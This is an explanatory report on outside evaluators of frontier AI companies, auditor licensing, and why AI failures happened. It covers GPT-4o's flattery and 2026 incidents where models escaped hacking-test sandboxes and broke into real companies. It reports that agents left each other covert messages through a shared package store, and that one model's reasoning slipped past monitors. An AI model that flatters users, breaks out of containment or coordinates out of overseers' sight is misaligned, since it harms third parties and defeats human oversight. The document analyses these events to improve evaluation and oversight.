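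METR had already tried something broader for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, though each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In September, after the Hugging Face attack became public, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, recommends that evaluations of this kind be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter. It suggests starting with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

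### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees had received Anthropic equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

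METR's reports of 5 November show how much difference redaction can make. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say so, and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

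Nobody outside the two organisations can see the redacted data, so readers of such a report can't check the reasoning and have to rely on METR's competence and honesty. An evaluator's qualifications therefore matter more than they would if readers could test the evidence themselves, as they can by rerunning a published benchmark.

METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February risk report, the company answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and let it read passages missing from the public version. METR noted that one judgement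 about a model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Someone without machine-learning expertise could have seen that 16 is a small number, but might not have known what better evidence to ask for.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, divides the work among four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
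| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, which can also teach it to cheat. METR will be able to examine versions of the model saved during training and records of what it did. OpenAI also has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

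The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This last restriction is awkward because assessors began working inside companies partly to study such models. But Transluce controls the rest of its report and can disclose what access OpenAI refused. It will also give the complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so the committee's members will get information that management didn't write. Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee as well.

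Information from employees is harder for the assessors to use. Apollo Research can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

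Some researchers thought OpenAI had broken its promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where employees message each other. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Employees outside a pre-approved group can contact Apollo Research's staff, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The terms are still better than those of 2025, when publishing anything required written approval. Whether they are good enough depends a lot on how often OpenAI uses its power to redact.

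OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is ordinary good practice for a security flaw that an attacker could use the next day, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its developers, particularly if the company releases the model in the meantime.

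### The fields these teams leave out

OpenAI's four embedded assessors all have machine-learning expertise and are studying how models behave or how to detect misbehaviour. None is assigned to judge whether a model would help someone grow a virus, what long conversations with a chatbot do to a depressed teenager, or whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. The assessments will therefore be most useful to Kolter and Christiano, the committee members who already know the most about what the assessors are studying, and won't fill the committee's gaps in biology and mental health.

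OpenAI does consult people in those fields. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it invited biology specialists to devise their own scenarios, try them on a model without safeguards and score how much the answers would help a novice. A network of physicians and a council on well-being advise it on mental health. But advisers are in a weaker position than experts embedded in the company with a right to publish. A physician who answers OpenAI's questions may not see the conversations that would show what to ask about.

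Anthropic's choice of auditors is somewhat broader. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. But METR has the deepest access, and its team's speciality is again machine learning. The biology evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Evaluators also need enough security expertise to protect themselves, because attackers who can't get into an AI company may try its assessor. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. As evaluators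 get more access, they will hold more valuable secrets. OpenAI requires its assessors to work on site in a secure environment, which reduces this problem but gives the company more control over how they work.

### Who counts as qualified?

Anthropic mainly wants its evaluators to be independent and to have expertise in assessing frontier models. That expertise includes understanding how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being trained. Independence rules out holding shares in the company under evaluation. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them, and they leave out some conflicts of interest. Goodfire would have a conflict in evaluating OpenAI even if it owned no OpenAI shares, because Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, has invested in Goodfire, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

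The EU's code of practice sets a more official standard. Under the code, companies should have their models evaluated by independent outsiders with significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of model evaluation and adequate information security. For evaluation teams generally, the code's indicative qualifications include a doctorate or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used evaluation, or three years' work in a relevant field. A company can do without outsiders if its model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

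The code's requirement for expertise in the particular risk is valuable. Under that rule, Apollo Research would be well qualified to test models for scheming but poorly qualified to test whether they give help with pathogens, however good its engineers are. A single licence for "AI auditors" could easily miss this distinction.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't define a qualified evaluator. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, with an expert in corporate compliance and an expert in AI model safety on each audit team. Legislators removed the audits before passing the bill. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to assess AI models and certify their developers.

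*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) is the fullest proposal. It would give auditors deep, secure access to non-public information so they can verify companies' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with relevant standards. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels". The first is a time-limited audit of a system, and the fourth is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper proposes the first level as the baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

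These levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, but they also affect who can do it. A machine-learning researcher can check an honest company's evaluations, but catching a dishonest company requires someone who can spot missing records and trace who had access to a system, which is closer to the work of a security investigator or a forensic accountant. Transluce's six-week pilot would presumably be near the bottom of this scale, and the four assessors at OpenAI don't have to prove the company honest.

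### How accountants qualify

Financial auditing is the usual model for these proposals. In the United States, accountants need a state licence to sign an audit of a company's financial statements. To get one, they must meet education requirements, pass a four-part exam and gain supervised experience. Firms that audit listed companies must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work and can punish them.

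If a company sells shares using false accounts, investors can sue the auditors who certified the accounts, and the auditors must then show that they investigated reasonably. Anthropic's planned listing would expose its financial auditors to this liability. METR has no comparable statutory liability for its conclusions about Anthropic's models, although a wrong conclusion could matter far more than an accounting error.

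Accountants have strict rules on independence, too. They can't hold shares in a client or audit their own work, and the partner in charge must hand over a listed client after five years. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail such rules. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and notes that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. This last objection is the most serious because an evaluator can't give itself a legal right to continue its work, though it could move to another office.

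Goodfire's findings are meant to help OpenAI's researchers debug and improve their models, so if it later assessed those models for the public, it would be partly auditing its own work. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, and he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. Both points are fair, but contract work shouldn't count as independent scrutiny of a company.

An examination can establish that auditors know their subject, but it won't make them willing to lose a large client. Investors in Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, weren't protected by its auditor's licences. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's most respected accounting firms and had plenty of people who could read Enron's accounts. In 2000, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services.

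### Should AI auditors need a licence now?

Without some entry requirement, any consultancy can sell an AI safety audit, and a company that wants a favourable result can look for an auditor likely to give it one. This is becoming more likely as demand for audits grows. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, have promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Most of their customers and directors couldn't tell a thorough review from a weak one. Licensing auditors would help them and give the public somewhere to complain about careless ones.

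The main argument for waiting is that nobody knows what to put in the examination. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may only have learned to game it. An AI auditor mostly has to decide what the rules should be, whereas an accountant can fail a company for breaking an existing one. If a state wrote an examination today, it would probably test methods that were out of date by the time anyone passed.

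A licence could also shrink a pool of auditors that is already too small. One that required a degree or years of formal employment might exclude some of the best people at breaking models, who are often self-taught.

The history of accounting weakens the argument for waiting, though. New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, decades before American companies had common accounting standards like today's, and licensed accountants then helped write those standards. But accountants in 1896 could draw on centuries of double-entry bookkeeping, while AI evaluators' methods are much less mature. AI models may also change their behaviour when they detect that they are being evaluated, a problem accountants didn't face with balance sheets.

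Licensing should cover auditors' conduct before it covers their technique. A regulator can require auditors to disclose who pays them, protect secrets, keep their repair work separate from their audits and report any access the company refused, even while the science of scheming is unsettled. Some of this exists voluntarily. Transluce will describe its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the minimum conditions for an evaluation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. Many of its principles come from auditing in other high-stakes industries. If companies routinely made such claims, auditors would at least have something definite to check, which would answer part of Cotra's objection.

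Technical qualifications could follow, one field at a time. Security testing has established professional practices, and biosecurity specialists have relevant work histories that a regulator can check, but research on scheming by AI models is only a few years old. The European Commission could start without creating a licence. Its choice of outside experts to evaluate models, and its reasons for rejecting others, could become the first official guide to who is qualified.

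## How can one tell whether missing knowledge caused a failure?

A company can make a bad decision with a room full of specialists, and a committee with no psychiatrist can make a mistake that a psychiatrist would have made too. Four questions about a particular failure help to establish whether missing knowledge caused it:

1. Who had the relevant knowledge at the time?
2. Did it reach the person or body that decided?
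3. Did the decider have the power and the motive to act on it?
4. Would a competent specialist, with only the information available then, have decided otherwise?

To find out where the knowledge was, an investigator can ask who knew about the danger and whether they told the decider. Questions about power and motive separate people who didn't understand the danger from those who understood it and went ahead, or who couldn't have stopped it anyway. To test whether missing knowledge caused the failure, the investigator can ask whether a competent specialist would have made the same choice. If so, appointing one would not have prevented the failure.

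The answers put the relevant knowledge in one of five states, and each state calls for a different remedy.

| State of the knowledge | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody in the organisation had it, though people elsewhere did | Hiring or consulting outsiders |
| Unconsulted | Someone in the organisation had it, but nobody asked them | A procedure that requires asking |
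| Overruled | The decider heard it and gave more weight to something else | Different incentives, or a specialist with power to block |
| Withheld | Someone kept relevant facts from the decider | Direct access to staff and documents |
| Nonexistent | Nobody anywhere had it yet | Research, or caution in the meantime |

Hiring more experts is the obvious remedy only when knowledge is missing. A single failure can also involve several states of knowledge, because different decision-makers may have known different things.

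### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users quickly complained that the chatbot praised everything they wrote. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea had potential. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

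OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), it blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, came out three days later and described the evidence the company had before the launch.

Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The small number of users who tried the new version in OpenAI's A/B test, which compared their reactions with other users', also seemed to like it. But some of the experienced model designers who try out each new version by hand had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

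OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but launches did not yet depend on their work. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, but this model was causing problems for ordinary users.

The company therefore had to choose between good measurements and a few experts' impressions. It launched because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

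The A/B test deserved less weight than it got. The update added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal probably made the model more agreeable, and that several changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well on the A/B test, but the test measured users' approval, which the model had been partly trained to win. The result could show that the training had worked, but it was poor evidence of whether the training had the right goal.

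Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported more about the experts' objection in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, reportedly thought the new version was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account is milder. The company acknowledges earlier discussions of the risk but maintains that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

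### Which state fits?

The risk of sycophantic models was already known. A researcher had described it in 2021, Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. People at OpenAI also noticed the problem in this model, so the company had the knowledge too.

At least some of the relevant knowledge reached the decision-makers, since OpenAI describes weighing the testers' objection against the numbers. They could have delayed the launch. Their motives were mixed, because the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI, and according to four employees, this version did well on that measure.

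A competent specialist would probably have waited, though perhaps not for long. The testers' vague unease was weak evidence for cancelling the update but a good reason to spend a few days testing whether the model praised bad business plans. The delay would have done little harm, because users already had a working version.

The failure is therefore best described as OpenAI overruling its testers. OpenAI also did not consult its researchers on emotional reliance, at least as part of its launch procedure. If the milder account of the testers' objection is right, this second problem was more serious than it looks, because those researchers might have recognised a strange tone as a known danger. OpenAI's promised changes address both problems. It added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when the evidence is qualitative and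 the A/B tests look good.

The decision about what to restore is a clearer case of overruling. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic. That version was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and by then nobody needed an expert to point out the problem. Whether psychiatric knowledge could have prevented the later mental-health cases is a separate question.

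### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI's testers could at least make their case before the launch. In an earlier episode, the people meant to review a model reportedly learned only afterwards that it had been used.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021 and says GPT-4 went through them, but this doesn't establish whether the review came before the first tests on the public. In a June 2024 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had been told that the board had not approved a 2022 test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that the search engine contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released.

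Microsoft at first denied this. A spokesman told the newspaper that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. The company had also told Semafor in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with earlier models. That could be true even if it switched to GPT-4 later.

Other evidence supports Kokotajlo. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered the chatbot's disturbing behaviour months before it became notorious in the United States. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders. In her account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the unreviewed test in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to TechCrunch's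 *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. These accounts may come from the same few people, so they are weaker evidence than independent confirmations. Still, the test probably happened much as Kokotajlo heard.

Whether knowledge was missing depends on whose decision is in question. Microsoft did not consult the safety board. If Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) is right that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to add GPT-4 to Bing slowly, Microsoft also overruled OpenAI's advice about the wider launch. The problem for OpenAI's directors was that information was withheld from them.

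The directors had other reasons to think that they weren't getting the facts. According to Hagey, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner accused Altman of repeatedly giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Another director, McCauley, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). These complaints preceded the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. A machine-learning researcher on the board would have been no better able to check the number of approvals without the records.

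It is less clear that better information would have changed what happened to users. Kokotajlo said the safety board learned of the Indian test through reports of odd behaviour, then did nothing to stop a wider release. Campbell didn't think the model posed a huge risk and worried mainly about the precedent. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #12* that the harm could last because the chatbot's strange conversations became training data for later models. This effect is plausible but hard to measure.

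So it matters which failure one is trying to explain. Withheld information explains why OpenAI's directors could not check whether the company was following its own safety procedures, but not why the chatbot behaved badly.

The trial also showed that judging a breakdown in reporting may take little technical knowledge. Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, their paid expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. When OpenAI's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer replied that he didn't need to. He was right about that, but his answer depended on the facts he had been asked to assume. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, gave them some support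 when she testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original nonprofit purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told his colleagues.

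### When experts get used to a danger

The test so far assumes that specialists would have recognised the danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a harder case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, but hot gas had escaped through one joint. The engineers had expected no damage to these rings. When they found some after a flight in 1981, they investigated, ran tests and concluded that the joint still had enough margin to be safe. After later flights they found more damage and repeated the process. Each time, they came to expect damage that they had once treated as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to find managers knowingly breaking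 safety rules to keep to a schedule, but concluded that they had mostly followed the rules.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers, including the vice-president for engineering, withdrew the recommendation. In terms of the five states, they overruled the engineers. But everyone involved had spent years in an organisation whose specialists had certified the joint as an acceptable risk.

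There was better evidence for the engineers' case than they presented. They concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which included a warm one, so the link with temperature looked weak. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the undamaged flights. Rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

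$$\binom{7}{4}\bigg/\binom{24}{4}=\frac{35}{10{,}626}\approx 0.003$$

or about 1 in 300. The engineers were right about the rings, but could have used a statistician.

Challenger is therefore a reason to imagine a specialist from outside the team when asking what a competent specialist would have done, since someone on the team may have grown used to the same danger. The GPT-4o case may have involved a mild version of this problem. The March version was already too flattering, so comparing the April update with it would reveal only the additional flattery. There is no direct evidence that this misled OpenAI's testers, who did object. But like the Thiokol engineers, they had a well-founded worry, and their organisation gave more weight to numbers.

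### Limits of the method

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about unfamiliar historical events and estimated how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. The same bias may affect anyone who now reads that testers thought GPT-4o felt "off", because they know what happened next. To judge how much weight the warning deserved, we would need to know how often the same testers had objected to updates that turned out to be fine, which OpenAI has not published.

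Companies also control much of the evidence. From OpenAI's first explanation alone, the GPT-4o failure looks like a training mistake that nobody noticed. In its second, OpenAI disclosed that testers had objected, and the newspaper investigation seven months later suggests that they had identified the problem more precisely than OpenAI acknowledged. As more evidence came out, the diagnosis moved from missing knowledge towards overruled knowledge. This may happen often, because it is usually less embarrassing for a company to say it didn't know about a problem than to admit it was warned. But employees who speak to reporters also have reputations to protect, and people tend to forget that they supported a launch that went badly.

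Successful warnings are harder still to find. If a tester's unease leads a company to fix a model before release, there is usually no scandal, lawsuit or public explanation. A collection of known failures will therefore contain many warnings that companies wrongly ignored, few that they rightly followed, and no false alarms. Such a collection can show how knowledge gets lost, but not how often, or how much a company would gain by deferring to its specialists more. To measure either, companies would have to record every objection before a launch, what they decided, and how the model later behaved. OpenAI's promise to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch could produce such a record, if the company kept the objections and let outsiders read them.

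## Which failures came from missing security knowledge?

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. A specialist security firm had built some of the tests, and the companies had their own security departments, so it is not obvious that anyone lacked the relevant knowledge.

### The open connection at Irregular

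Companies often measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. They switch off the model's usual safeguards to see what it could do without them. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, should keep the model away from real systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises run in an environment belonging to Irregular, the security testing firm. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a connection was open. Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" between the two firms and reported that neither had known about it until July.

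The earliest of these three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, and found all three the next day. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

The search had missed a set of records. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

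Anthropic already had the evidence and needed only a day to find the first three incidents, so the main problem was that nobody had looked. At least some of the people involved also appear to have understood security. Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav had helped the research organisation RAND write a well-known guide to protecting AI models, and Anthropic's security team had led a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences in April. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

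So no one drew on the relevant knowledge. A network engineer asked to confirm that the sandbox was sealed could have tried to reach an outside website from it. In one exercise, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website. Anyone can look up whether a web address is in use, and some addresses are permanently reserved for examples.

One possible reason for the misunderstanding is that not every test environment is sealed. Some have limited internet access to imitate real conditions, a source told CNN (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). If the right setting varies from test to test, someone has to check it each time.

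Anthropic now asks outside testers to do that. The testers should also let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and monitor each run as it happens. The instructions should forbid the model from using the internet, rather than state that there is no internet access.

Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security" but said its internal security had not contributed to them. That is narrowly true, because no model broke through Anthropic's own defences, but a company that gives a contractor an unrestricted model also needs to check the contractor's defences.

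### Meta, Google and OpenAI

| Company | Who ran the test environment | How the models got online | When | Made public (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | January, and from April | 30 July and September |
| Meta | Irregular | The same mistake | Before August | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular | Reportedly the same mistake | May | 18 September |
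| OpenAI | OpenAI | Models exploited unknown software flaws | July, with earlier access in May | 21 July |

Irregular told Meta about the incident and described it to CNN as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from OpenAI's case. Three companies relied on the same contractor, so one mistake could affect all of them.

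The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed its way into three websites that it treated as part of a security test. Google confirmed this about four months later. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping it quiet for months. If anyone at Google or Irregular understood the cause in May, a warning could have led Irregular's other clients to check their own tests well before late July, and the knowledge would count as withheld from them. But Anthropic's account says that Irregular learned of the misconfiguration only in July, which suggests that the cause was not yet understood in May. Lawyers also disagree about whether EU law covers such tests.

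Willison (2026) quotes a news report that also links Irregular to OpenAI's incidents, but at least the attack on Hugging Face began in an environment that OpenAI ran.

### The environment and the model

A sealed sandbox would have prevented the Irregular incidents, and sealing it is a security job. How a model behaves once it finds a way out is a separate question. With the same kind of open connection, Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was a real company, while a newer Anthropic research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

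Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, rather than leaving a connection open by mistake, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September it partly withdrew that judgement, because it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. The company then put several models through the same kind of simulated exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5. The models often treated the exercise as fake, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

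Better security can limit the damage from bad conduct, but security problems and conduct problems are hard to separate. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. A security engineer could install such a monitor without knowing about this weakness. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who investigated OpenAI's incident think better security controls alone won't prevent similar ones.

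### OpenAI's missed warnings

At OpenAI, people noticed the problem weeks before the attack. The agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, were using a shared store of software packages to leave each other messages. OpenAI later published a chronology:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
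- On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about.
- On 7 July, hacking evaluations resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. Three days earlier, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

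People at OpenAI had part of the relevant knowledge in May, but according to the company, the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Nothing published suggests that anyone hid the information from them. OpenAI has since concluded that such incidents may require security, safety, alignment and post-training specialists to work together. In June, the responders were dealing with a network problem and did not consult an alignment researcher, who might have been more worried that agents were cooperating without permission.

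The decision of 27 June is easier to defend than it now looks, because a hacking test should produce suspicious activity and the staff who watch it have good reason to expect alarms. They may also get used to them, as the shuttle engineers got used to damaged O-rings. But the responders had found agents using the software store to get into other parts of the network, which was not part of the exercise. A specialist from outside the team would probably have paused the test.

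By 5 July the case for a longer pause was strong. Responders had found an administrator-level break-in, but the tests resumed two days later. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so keeping it offline would not have delayed a launch. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

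Some of the knowledge did not exist, because the agents used software flaws that nobody had reported, so no specialist could have fixed them in advance. But security engineers routinely plan for unknown flaws by building several independent barriers. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, though it did less of this for research. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

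Most of this account comes from OpenAI. It asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Their review therefore can't establish who knew what in May and June, or whether anyone had argued for stopping the tests.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

The other main security problem is protecting model weights and company secrets from theft. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, though not from the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. Their reasons were that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and that they believed he was a private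 individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

OpenAI's executives may have been right about the hacker. But a company mostly sees attacks on itself, while the FBI can compare one intrusion with many others. Unless OpenAI employed people experienced in tracing foreign intelligence services, it lacked this knowledge, and its executives chose not to consult the people who had it. A competent security specialist would probably have told the authorities, since a confidential report would have done OpenAI little harm.

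Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, then wrote to the board that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. If he was right, the directors received a valid warning and gave other concerns more weight. But he was not a security practitioner, and OpenAI disputed his description of its defences. In June 2024, the month before the newspaper's report, OpenAI added Nakasone, the former head of US Cyber Command, to its board.

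### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND guide that Lahav helped write, defines five security levels according to which attackers a company at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
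| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

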